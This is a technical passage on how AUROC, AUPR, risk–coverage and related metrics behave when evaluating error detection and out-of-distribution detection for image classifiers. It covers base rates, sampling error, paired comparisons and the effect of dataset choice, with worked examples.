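A random score has an AUPR about equal to the share of positive cases, so the same AUPR can be impressive on one dataset and poor on another. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's error-detection results, the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was ten percentage points lower on CIFAR-100 than on MNIST, but the AUPR was higher, at 62% compared with 48%. The positive cases were the network's errors, which made up 1.7% of the test images on MNIST and 21% on CIFAR-100. The MNIST AUPR was therefore about 28 times what a random score would achieve, and the CIFAR-100 AUPR only three times. On three text tasks with error rates of 2.5%, 7.3% and 13%, the AUROC was 89% each time, while the AUPR was 35%, 42% and 53% respectively.

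AUPR also depends on which group counts as positive. With correct predictions as the positive cases, the AUPR on MNIST rounded to 100%, but a random score would achieve 98%. AUROC stays the same if the tester swaps the groups and reverses the sign of the score.

In error detection, the base rate comes from the classifier's performance on the test set, but in OOD detection it depends on how many inputs the tester takes from each dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel's score had an AUROC of 95% both for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes and for distinguishing film reviews from product reviews. With the OOD inputs as the positive cases, the AUPR was 97% in the first test, where 67% of the inputs were OOD, and 60% in the second, where 11% were. Neither share was an estimate of how often a deployed classifier would meet such inputs, so the AUPR is harder to interpret in OOD detection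 than in error detection.

### Curves that cross

AUROC can also hide differences between parts of the curve. For example, suppose a classifier makes 50 errors in 1,000 predictions, and two different scores for it each give an ROC curve made of straight lines between a few points.

| False-positive rate | True-positive rate, score E | True-positive rate, score F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
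| 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Score F has the larger area, 0.86 against 0.79 for score E. But a user who can tolerate only 19 false alarms, a false-positive rate of 0.02, would catch 30 of the 50 errors with E and 10 with F. The curves cross at a false-positive rate of about 0.13, and F catches more errors only above that rate.

We would expect E's curve if the sampled predictions disagreed strongly on 60% of the errors and agreed on the rest as closely as they do on most correct predictions. The detector would find the first group with few false alarms but could do no better than chance on the second. F separates errors from correct predictions less sharply among the highest scores, but it gives nearly all the errors a moderately high score.

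A common supplement to AUROC is the false-positive rate at a true-positive rate of 95%. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the positive cases, then reports the share of negative cases that it also flags. Lower values are better, so F (0.60) again does better than E (0.88). This metric suits a user who must catch nearly every positive case and accepts many false alarms. Some OOD studies count the ID inputs as positive instead. The metric is then the share of OOD inputs that the detector lets through when it lets through 95% of the ID inputs, which is closer to what a user with a limit on false alarms wants to know.

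Gillis and Spadon report this metric next to AUROC for detectors that all use the same network, trained on CIFAR-10. On OOD images that resemble the training data, mutual information, computed from 32 output layers trained to disagree, had almost the same AUROC as the maximum softmax probability (0.858 against 0.859), but a much higher false-positive rate at 95% (0.663 against 0.531). On less similar images, a score called energy, based on the sum of the exponentials of the logits, had a higher AUROC than the maximum softmax probability (0.915 against 0.909), but also a higher false-positive rate (0.364 against 0.282). These figures are averages over two or three OOD datasets, so the curves may not cross on any single dataset.

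In the same comparison, a disagreement score based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between pairs of output layers had an AUROC of 0.817 but a false-positive rate of 1.000. Tied scores could explain this. If more than 5% of the OOD inputs had a score of exactly zero, the lowest value possible, catching 95% of them would require a threshold of zero, which would flag every input. The output layers in this ensemble differed only in their random starting weights and had become very similar, so such ties are plausible.

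The area under only the left part of the curve is a better summary for users who can tolerate few false alarms. *The contrasting properties of conservation and correlated phylogeny*, a study of protein structure and function, used the area up to a false-positive rate of 0.1 to favour methods that do well at low false-positive rates. In this range, a perfect score has an area of 0.1 and a random one has 0.005. Score E would have 0.055 and score F 0.030, which reverses their order by full area. Risk–coverage metrics, which track the classifier's error rate as it rejects more of its uncertain inputs, also depend on the base rate.

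### Sampling error

An AUROC computed from a test set is an estimate, and other test images from the same source would give a slightly different value. A formula by Hanley and McNeil approximates its standard error. With an AUROC of A, n₁ positive cases and n₀ negative cases,

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀),

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A).

The first term would be enough only if the pairs were independent. Each error is paired with every correct prediction, so one error with an unusually low score can put thousands of pairs in the wrong order. The other two terms account for this dependence. Q₁ is the probability that two random positive cases both score higher than one random negative case, and Q₂ is the probability that one random positive case scores higher than two random negative cases. The expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ are exact if the scores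 in both groups follow exponential distributions, and approximate otherwise.

Suppose a classifier gets 50 of 10,000 images wrong, as a good network might on the MNIST test set, and its score has an AUROC of 0.98. Then Q₁ is 0.9608, Q₂ is 0.9701 and A² is 0.9604, so

SE² = (0.0196 + 0.0188 + 96.5) / 497,500 ≈ 0.000194,

and the standard error is about 0.014. Treating the 497,500 pairs as independent would give 0.0002, which is 70 times too small.

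Nearly all of the total comes from the last term, which is about (Q₂ − A²)/n₁ after the division, so the precision depends almost entirely on the number of errors. Ten times as many correct predictions would leave the standard error at 0.014, while 200 errors in 10,000 images would halve it to 0.007. Error detection is therefore hard to measure on easy datasets, where a very accurate classifier makes few errors to rank.

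The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from 0.953 to 1.007. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so the interval is only a rough guide this close to the limit. An alternative, the bootstrap, draws many new test sets of the same size from the original, allowing repeats, and recomputes the AUROC on each. The middle 95% of the results form an interval that cannot go past 1. *Substantial diagnostic impact of blood culture independent molecular methods in bloodstream infections* used 1,000 such repetitions for its confidence intervals.

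AUROC estimates are much less certain when the AUROC is lower and the sample is small. *The utility of angiopoietin-2 and blood cell-derived biomarker indices*, a study of acute lung failure, applied the Hanley–McNeil formula to an expected AUROC of 0.75 with 41 positive and 152 negative cases. The standard error was 0.047, and the 95% interval ran from about 0.66 to 0.84.

All of these calculations treat the trained network and its sampled predictions as fixed. Retraining the network can change the AUROC far more than using new test images would. In Gillis and Spadon's tests, the AUROC of the score that reached 0.792 had a standard deviation of 0.076 across ten training runs. For an AUROC of 0.792 measured on 5,000 images of each kind, the Hanley–McNeil formula would give a standard error of only 0.0045. A narrow interval from one training run is therefore weak evidence of how well a method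 performs in general.

### Comparing two scores on the same images

Suppose softmax variance and mutual information have AUROCs of 0.965 and 0.980 on the same 10,000 images, and each has a standard error of about 0.014. If the two estimates were independent, their difference would have a standard error of √2 × 0.014 ≈ 0.020, and a gap of 0.015 would mean little. But both scores come from the same sampled predictions for the same images. An error on which all the samples agree gets a low value from both, so the two AUROCs tend to be too high or too low together. The variance of the difference is

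SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂,

where r is the correlation between the two estimates. With r = 0.9, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.006, and the gap of 0.015 is more than twice as large.

DeLong's method estimates this from the data, without assuming a distribution for the scores. For each positive case, it computes the share of negative cases that score lower, and for each negative case, the share of positive cases that score higher. In the example with six inputs, the errors at 0.05 and 0.10 have shares of 0.75 and 1, which average to the AUROC of 0.875. The four correct predictions have shares of 1, 1, 1 and 0.5, which also average to 0.875. To compare two scores, the tester subtracts one score's share from the other's for each input, so an input that both scores rank equally badly has a difference of zero. The tester then divides the variance of these differences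 among the positive cases by n₁, divides their variance among the negative cases by n₀, and adds the two results to estimate the squared standard error of the difference in AUROC.

A paired comparison at a single threshold is simpler. The protein study compared methods at a false-positive rate of 0.1 with McNemar's test, which uses only the positive cases that one method detects and the other misses. If the first method alone detects a cases and the second alone detects b, the test statistic is (a − b)²/(a + b), and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. At a false-positive rate of 0.02, score E detects 30 errors and score F detects 10. If E detects all 10 of the errors that F does, a is 20, b is 0 and the statistic is 20.

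Neither test accounts for variation between training runs. Accounting for it requires pairing the runs themselves. Gillis and Spadon train both methods in each comparison with the same ten random seeds, then test whether the average difference is large compared with its variation across seeds. Mutual information had an average AUROC of 0.843 with one way of training the output layers and 0.858 with another. The difference was only 0.015, but about ten times its standard error.

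Making more comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. Wilson and colleagues make 16 comparisons between last-layer and full-network sampling, using four AUROC metrics on each of four image datasets. If the two methods were equally good, testing each comparison at the 5% level would still produce 0.8 significant differences on average. Medical studies vary in whether they correct for this. *Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* used DeLong's method to compare predictions of hospital deaths without correcting for multiple comparisons, whereas the bloodstream-infection study applied the Bonferroni–Holm method, which requires stronger evidence for significance when there are more tests.

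## Separating correct from incorrect predictions

For VARROC-ID, the positive cases are the ID test images that the classifier misclassifies, and the negative cases are those it classifies correctly. The predicted class and the score (softmax variance or mutual information) come from the same sampled predictions.

### The best possible score

If e(x) is the probability that the classifier is wrong about input x, no score can be expected to achieve a higher AUROC than e(x) itself. The AUROC depends only on how a score ranks pairs of inputs where the classifier gets one right and the other wrong. For two inputs x and x′, the classifier is wrong only about x with probability e(x)(1 − e(x′)), and wrong only about x′ with probability e(x′)(1 − e(x)). The first probability exceeds the second by e(x) − e(x′), so ranking the input with the higher error probability first is always best.

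The error probability doesn't depend on why the classifier might be wrong. It is 0.5 for a mark halfway between a 4 and a 9, and it could also be 0.5 for a clearly written 7 in a style that the training data hardly covered. The best score for error detection ranks these two inputs equally, whereas mutual information should be much higher for the 7. A perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty can therefore detect errors less well than a score that combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

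If the probabilities in the mean prediction are accurate, e(x) is 1 minus the largest of them. This helps explain why Hendrycks and Gimpel's maximum softmax probability was such a strong baseline, since AUROC depends only on how a score ranks the inputs. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared scores from several research fields that rarely test their methods against each other's, and maximum softmax probability did best overall.

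A very confident mean prediction always keeps softmax variance small, so how it ranks inputs depends partly on the mean prediction. This makes softmax variance a less pure measure of ignorance than it seems, but helps it separate correct predictions from incorrect ones.

Whether aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty is better at detecting mistakes depends on the mistakes in the test set. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) adds a small module to a trained network without changing the network itself. The module gives an aleatoric score, which is a noise level it learns to predict, and an epistemic score, which is the change in the network's output when the module alters its internal features. On GLV2, a medical image dataset, the aleatoric score detected mistakes with an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.769 for the epistemic score. On HAM10000, another medical dataset, the epistemic score did better, with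 0.855 compared with 0.769. Xu and Fan suggest that different sources of uncertainty dominate in the two datasets. Neither score uses sampled predictions, so these results illustrate the general point but are not evidence about softmax variance or mutual information.

### An example with three kinds of input

A hypothetical test set of 1,000 inputs has 800 clear inputs, 100 ambiguous ones and 100 of a rare kind. The classifier gets all the clear inputs right but misclassifies 50 of the ambiguous ones and 20 of the rare ones. Pairing each of its 70 errors with each of its 930 correct predictions gives 65,100 pairs.

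| Kind of input | Correct | Wrong | MI | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Ambiguous | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Rare | 80 | 20 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Here MI measures ignorance perfectly, so it is positive only for rare inputs. Each of the 20 errors on rare inputs scores higher than 850 correct predictions and ties with 80. A tie counts as half a correctly ordered pair, so each of these errors contributes 890 pairs. Each of the 50 errors on ambiguous inputs ties with 850 correct predictions and scores lower than 80, so it contributes 425. There are 65,100 pairs of an error and a correct prediction, so the AUROC is (20 × 890 + 50 × 425) / 65,100 = 0.60.

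Predictive entropy is highest on the ambiguous inputs. Each error on them scores higher than 880 correct predictions and ties with 50, which gives a count of 905 when a tie counts as half. Each error on a rare input scores higher than 800 correct predictions, ties with 80 and scores lower than 50, which gives a count of 840. There are 65,100 pairs of an error and a correct prediction, so the AUROC is (50 × 905 + 20 × 840) / 65,100 = 0.95.

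The three groups have error probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 0.2, so predictive entropy ranks them in the ideal order. No score that treats the inputs within a group alike could do better than 0.95. The maximum is below 1 because nothing distinguishes the ambiguous inputs that the classifier happens to get right from those it gets wrong. A low VARROC-ID can therefore mean that the test set contains many such errors, which no score could predict.

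Nearly all of MI's disadvantage comes from the ties between ambiguous and clear inputs. A score that ranked both difficult groups above the clear one, but in the wrong order, would still have an AUROC of 0.91. Removing the ambiguous inputs from the test set would raise MI's AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 without changing the classifier or the sampled predictions. Predictive entropy would also have an AUROC of 0.95, because it ranks the remaining inputs in the same order as MI.

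### Every classifier makes its own mistakes

The example compares two scores for one classifier, but comparing two classifiers is harder. Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) point out in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* that the positive cases are the model's own mistakes, so the detection problem differs from model to model. They conclude that AUROCs for error detection cannot be compared directly between models.

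A less accurate model can even have a higher AUROC. Suppose a second classifier is the same as the one in the example, except that it never learned one of the classes. It gets 100 of the clear inputs wrong, which reduces its accuracy from 93% to 83%, but its predictions for them are very uncertain, with a predictive entropy of 1.5, higher than that of any correct prediction. The number of pairs in the wrong order, counting ties as half, is still 3,050, but there are now 170 × 830 = 141,100 pairs. The AUROC of predictive entropy therefore rises from 0.953 to 0.978. If MI is 0.5 for the new errors, its AUROC rises from 0.60 to 0.83.

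Jaeger and colleagues make the same criticism of any score that requires altering the classifier, for example by adding dropout or changing the loss function. If the change makes the classifier worse, the added errors may be easy to detect, which would raise the AUROC. Reporting accuracy next to AUROC would expose this, but someone would still have to decide how to weigh the two.

Averaging an ensemble's predictions tends to correct the mistakes that disagreement would have flagged. Suppose seven of ten networks confidently choose the right class for an image and the other three confidently choose the same wrong class. The mean prediction is right, but the variance is 0.21 and MI is 0.61 nats. Both scores are high for a correct prediction, which lowers the AUROC. If one of the three mistaken networks made the prediction alone, and the other nine were used only to measure disagreement, the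 same image would be an error with a high score, which would raise the AUROC. The errors that remain after averaging are more often those on which most networks agree, and these are the hardest to detect with variance or MI.

Ashukha and colleagues accept AUROC comparisons in many OOD detection problems, where every model separates the same OOD inputs from the same ID inputs. In VARROC-OOD, the positive cases are the same for every model, but the negative cases are only the ID inputs that the model classifies correctly. The two classifiers above would have 930 and 830 negative cases, and the less accurate one would be tested on fewer of the difficult ID images. If the models have similar accuracy, the effect is smaller than in error detection, because most of the negative cases are then the same.

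The objection is strongest when the models differ a lot in accuracy. If two classifiers make mostly the same mistakes, a large difference in AUROC must come mainly from the scores. If they make different mistakes, each AUROC still correctly describes how well a score detects its own classifier's errors, but the difference between the AUROCs can't be treated as a difference in the quality of the uncertainty estimates.

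### Holding the classifier fixed

One option is to keep the predictions the same and vary only the score. Comparing VARROC-ID with VARROC-MI-ID for a single method does this, because variance and MI are computed from the same sampled predictions and so share the same mean prediction and errors. Xu and Fan's two scores can be compared for the same reason.

This problem affects some comparisons between sampling methods more than others. Wilson and colleagues take the predicted class from each method's own mean prediction, so a deep ensemble and MC dropout can make different errors. Their two linearised methods, one sampling all the network's weights and the other only those in the last layer, should agree much more closely. For classification, they train the linear model to reproduce the original network's outputs, which centres both methods' sampled logits on that network's logits. The mean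 predictions can still differ, because the softmax is not linear and ten samples give a noisy average, but the two methods should usually predict the same class. The problem therefore affects the paper's main comparison, between last-layer and full-network sampling, less than its comparisons with deep ensembles or SWAG. The table of image results lists the AUROCs, log predictive density, running time and memory use, but not accuracy, which would help readers judge those other comparisons.

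A tester could remove the problem by having every method score the same predictions. The original network would choose the class for each image, and each method would supply only the variance of that class's probability or the MI. Wilson and colleagues fix the mean in this way for their log predictive density. However, the comparison would then ignore any improvement in a deep ensemble's predictions, which is one of the main reasons to train an ensemble. The ensemble's variance would also sometimes be for a class that it would not have chosen.

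Jaeger and colleagues keep only the network architecture and training procedure the same for all scores, with some exceptions. If a score's method changes the classifier, they want the evaluation to include the effect. They argue that the real aim is to avoid silent failures, mistakes that nobody notices. A developer can reduce these by making the classifier more accurate or by detecting more of its mistakes, and a measure that ignores accuracy assesses only the detection.

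### Area under the risk–coverage curve

Selective classification is the practice of accepting a classifier's more certain predictions and rejecting the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs accepted, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Sort the N test inputs from the most certain to the least, and let w_j be 1 if prediction j is wrong and 0 if it is right. The selective risk when the user accepts the first i inputs is

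R_i = (w_1 + … + w_i) / i,

and the area under the risk–coverage curve is its average over all levels of coverage:

AURC = (R_1 + … + R_N) / N.

A lower area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is better, and a random score has an AURC about equal to the classifier's overall error rate. Ashukha and colleagues discuss the same curve using accuracy instead of risk. They recommend rejecting a set number of inputs instead of using a fixed confidence threshold, because two models can put very different numbers of inputs above the same threshold. The same advice applies to softmax variance, whose scale also differs between methods.

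AURC differs from AUROC in two ways. It rewards accuracy, which is why Jaeger and colleagues proposed it as the main measure for failure detection. It also gives much more weight to errors among the most certain predictions. An error in position j adds 1/i to the selective risk at every coverage from j onwards, so its contribution to AURC is

(1/j + 1/(j + 1) + … + 1/N) / N.

With 1,000 inputs, an error in the first position contributes 0.0075, and one just past the middle contributes 0.0007, about a tenth as much.

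Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider AURC's weighting of high-confidence errors excessive. Three of them were among the four people who had recommended AURC in 2022. On CIFAR-10, they compared predictive entropy from MC dropout with DeepGamblers, a training method that gives the network an option to abstain. DeepGamblers was more accurate and ranked its errors better, but its AURC was worse because of a few errors among its most certain predictions. Only four of its 446 errors were in roughly the most certain quarter of the test set. The images behind such high-confidence errors were often ambiguous or mislabeled, so Traub and colleagues suspect that AURC magnifies the effect of bad labels.

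The heavy weight on these errors is appropriate for some users. A hospital that accepts only the most certain tenth of predictions, for example, cares about errors in that tenth and not about how the rest are ranked. But it could measure the selective risk at 10% coverage directly instead of averaging over levels of coverage it will never use.

### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues replace selective risk with generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all inputs instead of the number accepted:

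G_i = (w_1 + … + w_i) / N.

This is the share of all inputs that become silent failures. Its average over all levels of coverage is the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, or AUGRC. An error's weight now falls in a straight line from the most certain position to the least certain, so one in first place counts only twice as much as one in the middle. With accuracy a, the measure is a simple function of AUROC:

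AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½ · (1 − a)².

If two test inputs are drawn at random and the second one's score is the threshold, AUGRC is the probability that the first prediction is an error and the user accepts it. The first term covers the case where the second prediction is correct but less certain than the error. The second term covers the case where both predictions are errors, in which case the first is more certain half of the time. The second term is also the lowest AUGRC that any score can achieve for a given classifier.

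Raising either accuracy or AUROC while the other stays the same always lowers AUGRC, which is an improvement. The formula can also be used to compare the two effects. At 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90, AUGRC is 0.0060. Raising accuracy to 96% lowers it to 0.0046, the same improvement as raising AUROC to 0.93. In a comparison of sampling methods, a small difference in accuracy can therefore matter more to a user than a difference of 0.01 in VARROC-ID.

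If two scores use the same predictions, accuracy is constant, so AUGRC ranks them in the same order as AUROC. Replacing AUROC with AUGRC would therefore not change whether variance or MI ranks higher for the same sampled predictions, but replacing it with AURC could.

Traub and colleagues compared AURC and AUGRC on six image datasets with 13 uncertainty scores. The three best scores differed between the two measures on five of the datasets. The ranking under each measure was mostly stable across 500 bootstrap samples of each test set, so the differences are unlikely to come from which images happened to be in the test set. The choice of measure can therefore change which method a study recommends.

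AUGRC can also account for some errors being worse than others, which AUROC cannot. The value w_j can be any loss, not just 0 or 1, so a missed tumour can be given a higher loss than a false alarm. The formula that connects AUGRC to AUROC does not apply to these other losses.

### Normalised measures and the prediction rejection ratio

Several measures try to remove the effect of accuracy again, so that only the quality of the ranking remains. The excess AURC subtracts the AURC of a perfect ranking. For a classifier with error rate r, this is approximately

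AURC* = r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r).

The normalised AURC also divides by the largest improvement that a ranking could make over a random one:

NAURC = (AURC − AURC*) / (r − AURC*).

It is 0 for a perfect ranking and about 1 for a random one. Traub and colleagues note that it is a linear function of AURC for a given classifier, so it also gives heavy weight to the errors the classifier is most certain about.

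*Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) uses the prediction rejection ratio (PRR). The measure assumes that the most uncertain inputs go to an expert who always gives the right label. A curve shows the errors that remain, as a share of all inputs, against the share handed over. A random score gives a straight line down to zero. With a perfect score, all the errors go to the expert first. PRR is the area between the random line and the score's curve, divided by the area between the random line and the perfect curve.

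The errors that remain are the accepted ones, so this plot is the generalised risk curve drawn from the other end, and the area under it is AUGRC. The areas under the random and perfect curves are r/2 and r²/2. This gives

PRR = (r/2 − AUGRC) / (r/2 − r²/2),

and putting in the formula for AUGRC reduces it to

PRR = 2 · AUROC − 1.

PRR is therefore AUROC on a scale where a random score gets 0 instead of 0.5. It rewards nothing that AUROC does not.

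The table gives all these measures for the three-group example and for the second classifier, which never learned one of the classes. The values hold if the user accepts tied inputs in random order.

| Classifier and score | AUROC | PRR | NAURC | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 93% accurate, predictive entropy | 0.953 | 0.906 | 0.049 | 0.0058 | 0.0055 |
| 93% accurate, MI | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.797 | 0.0563 | 0.0285 |
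| 83% accurate, predictive entropy | 0.978 | 0.957 | 0.024 | 0.0191 | 0.0175 |

Predictive entropy scores better on the less accurate classifier under AUROC, PRR and NAURC, but better on the more accurate one under AURC and AUGRC. Silent failures are about a third as common with the more accurate classifier.

Malinin and colleagues adopted PRR because AUPR rises with the error rate. On CIFAR-10, with maximum softmax probability as the score, a single network had an error rate of 8.0% and an AUPR of 48.2%, while an ensemble of 100 networks had 6.2% and 43.9%. The single network has the higher AUPR mainly because it makes more errors. The ensemble has the higher PRR, at 86.8% against 84.6%. Malinin and colleagues conclude that PRR allows comparisons between models with different error rates. Its scale doesn't shift with the error rate, but the two models still have different positive cases,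 so Ashukha and colleagues' objection applies to PRR as much as to AUROC.

These figures correspond to AUROCs of 0.923 for the single network and 0.934 for the ensemble. By the formula above, the ensemble lowers AUGRC from 0.0089 to 0.0058, which means about a third fewer silent failures. Combining the ensemble's accuracy with the single network's AUROC would give an AUGRC of 0.0064, so about four fifths of the gain comes from making fewer mistakes and a fifth from ranking them better.

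Xu and Fan's 2026 results show how much a study can miss by reporting only AUROC. On GLV2, MC dropout and Xu and Fan's epistemic score had almost the same AUROC (0.768 and 0.769), but their AURCs were 0.027 and 0.034. Neither method retrains the network, so the epistemic score most likely left more errors among the most certain predictions, although averaging the dropout passes may also have corrected some mistakes. The AURC gap was much wider between PostNet, which trains its own classifier, and IGRUE, another method in the comparison. PostNet's aleatoric score had a slightly higher AUROC (0.671 against 0.642), but its AURC was three times as high (0.182 against 0.058), which suggests that PostNet's classifier made many more mistakes.

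## How the choice of datasets changes the result

In OOD detection, the tester chooses the positive cases by picking a second dataset. The same score for the same classifier can have an AUROC of 0.97 with one OOD dataset and 0.91 with another, and changing the dataset can change which of two scores has the higher AUROC.

### Common pairs

In their 2026 paper, Wilson and colleagues pair each ID dataset with one OOD dataset. The table gives the AUROCs for last-layer sampling.

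| ID dataset | Number of classes | OOD dataset | Softmax variance | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 10 | MNIST | 0.965 | 0.975 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.896 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.838 | 0.878 |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | iNaturalist plants | 0.773 | 0.918 |

FashionMNIST and MNIST both consist of small grey shapes on a black background, but FashionMNIST shows clothing and MNIST shows digits. This pair tests whether a score detects a large change in content. The deep ensemble's mutual information already has an AUROC of 0.998 on it, so the pair is of little use for comparing good methods.

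CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more alike. Both contain colour photographs of single objects at 32 by 32 pixels, so a detector has to recognise that the class is new. Training on CIFAR-100 and using CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, instead of the reverse, involves the same photographs but lowers the AUROC of every method except SWAG. Results in the 2025 paper by Wilson and colleagues suggest that this is because, with a hundred classes, the samples disagree more on familiar images and less on unfamiliar ones, which makes the two groups harder to separate. Their CIFAR-10 network was 92.5% accurate and their CIFAR-100 network 75%. From the first network to the second, the deep ensemble's median softmax variance rose from 0.00000008 to 0.0009 on correct predictions and fell from 0.106 to 0.067 on OOD images.

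The ImageNet pair uses photographs of plants from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife observations, and tests whether a method works with large images and many classes. It is the hardest of the four pairs for softmax variance but the second easiest for MI. The gap between their AUROCs is 0.010 or less with ten classes, 0.040 with a hundred and 0.145 with a thousand. The ceiling on softmax variance would produce this pattern if the samples scatter over many classes. But the networks and images also differ between the pairs, so the table cannot show that the number of classes is the cause.

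Another common pair is CIFAR-10 with SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The two datasets differ in both the content and the look of their images, so this pair is usually easier than CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100.

### Near and far OOD

Researchers call a dataset near or far OOD depending on how much it resembles the ID data. Under the definition in *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for OOD detection, near datasets differ from the ID data only in their classes. Far datasets also differ obviously in the kind of image. The later version by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, uses these groups:

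| ID dataset | Near OOD | Far OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Tiny ImageNet contains shrunken ImageNet photographs from 200 classes. Textures contains images of surface patterns, and Places365 contains images of scenes. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that the usual thousand classes come from. NINCO has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues selected by hand in 2023.

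For the two CIFAR datasets, Zhang and colleagues sorted the OOD datasets into near and far groups by what the images show. The thousand ImageNet classes are too varied for that, so they grouped the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. They report that AUROCs often differ widely between the near and far groups. On ImageNet, this result is partly circular, because a dataset counts as near if existing detectors do poorly on it. The result shows that some datasets are consistently harder than others, but not that they are harder because they resemble the ID classes. The order of difficulty could also be different for a new kind of score.

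*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) tested a network trained on CIFAR-10 against one dataset far from CIFAR-10 and two near it, and averaged the AUROCs over 25 runs.

| Score | SVHN (far) | CIFAR-100 (near) | Tiny ImageNet (near) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of a single network's softmax vector | 0.944 | 0.894 | 0.884 |
| Predictive entropy, ensemble of five | 0.977 | 0.921 | 0.901 |
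| MI, ensemble of five | 0.972 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

All three scores do better on SVHN than on the two near datasets, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. Of the two ensemble scores, predictive entropy leads by 0.008 on CIFAR-100, and MI leads by 0.008 on Tiny ImageNet. The margins of error for the four underlying AUROCs are 0.0003 or less, so this reversal is unlikely to be noise. Averaging over the near datasets would hide it, because both scores average 0.911.

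The ID dataset matters as much as the OOD dataset. With Tiny ImageNet as the OOD dataset, the single network's entropy had an AUROC of 0.884 when the network was trained on CIFAR-10 and 0.815 when it was trained on CIFAR-100.

The 2026 paper by Wilson and colleagues includes only one ImageNet pair, which counts as far under this grouping. The AUROCs for that pair are therefore poor evidence of how the same methods would do on SSB-hard or NINCO.

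### Familiar classes in the OOD dataset

An OOD dataset can contain objects from the classes that the classifier was trained on. Tiny ImageNet includes some of the same kinds of animals and vehicles as CIFAR-10. Places365 labels photographs by scene, so one labelled as a harbour may well show a ship, which is a CIFAR-10 class. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects") is an attempt to avoid the same problem for ImageNet.

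The effect on AUROC is easy to estimate. Suppose a share c of the OOD images show familiar classes and score like correctly classified ID images. Each of them then ranks above a random ID image half of the time. If the score's AUROC on the remaining OOD images is A, the measured value is

(1 − c) · A + c/2.

If 1,203 images in a set of 10,000 overlapped, the overlapping fraction c would be about 0.12. An AUROC of 0.95 would then fall to 0.90, and a perfect detector would score only 0.94. An AUROC of A would fall by c(A − ½), so higher scores would lose more and the gaps between methods would narrow.

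The overlap can also favour the wrong method. A score that correctly ranks Tiny ImageNet's dogs and cars as familiar would lose AUROC, while one that ranks them as unfamiliar because of the photographs' style would not. Correcting this requires finding and removing the overlapping images.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share no class names, but some of their classes are closely related. CIFAR-100 has a class for pickup trucks, while the truck class in CIFAR-10 covers only big trucks. A classifier that confidently calls a pickup a truck is therefore wrong according to the labels, although its answer is nearly right in ordinary speech.

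How much similar classes lower the AUROC depends on which dataset supplies the unfamiliar (OOD) images. When it is CIFAR-100, pickups make up 1% of the OOD images, so even if all of them scored like familiar trucks, an AUROC of 0.90 would fall by only 0.004. When it is CIFAR-10, trucks make up 10% of the OOD images, and the same assumption gives a loss of 0.04. In Wilson and colleagues' 2026 paper, the deep ensemble's softmax-variance AUROC was 0.909 in the first direction and 0.797 in the second. Trucks could explain about 0.03 of that difference, and other related classes, such as dogs and wolves, might explain more of it.

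### Whether a correct prediction is possible

Wilson and colleagues justify the OOD test by saying that on an OOD input "a correct prediction cannot be made". This is true when the input belongs to a new class, because the classifier can only choose among the classes it knows. For example, a network trained on clothing cannot label a handwritten 7 correctly. The claim holds for all four of their pairs, apart from borderline cases such as the trucks.

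An image can come from a different distribution than the training data and still show a known class. A blurred photograph of a dog comes from a different distribution than sharp photographs, but "dog" is still the right answer. Researchers disagree about whether to call such images out-of-distribution (OOD). Zhang and colleagues count them as in-distribution (ID) because their labels are familiar, and describe the change in appearance as a covariate shift. But under their formal definition, a distribution is OOD if nearly all its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none, so heavily blurred photographs of dogs would be OOD for a classifier trained only on sharp ones. Mukhoti and colleagues treat corrupted CIFAR-10 images as OOD, and plot how AUROC changes as the corruption gets stronger.

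The best score flags every corrupted image if those images are the positive cases, but none of them if they belong to the ID group. Zhang and colleagues call the second arrangement full-spectrum detection, and found it a significant challenge for all the methods they tried. Existing scores therefore seem to react to changes in appearance as well as to new classes.

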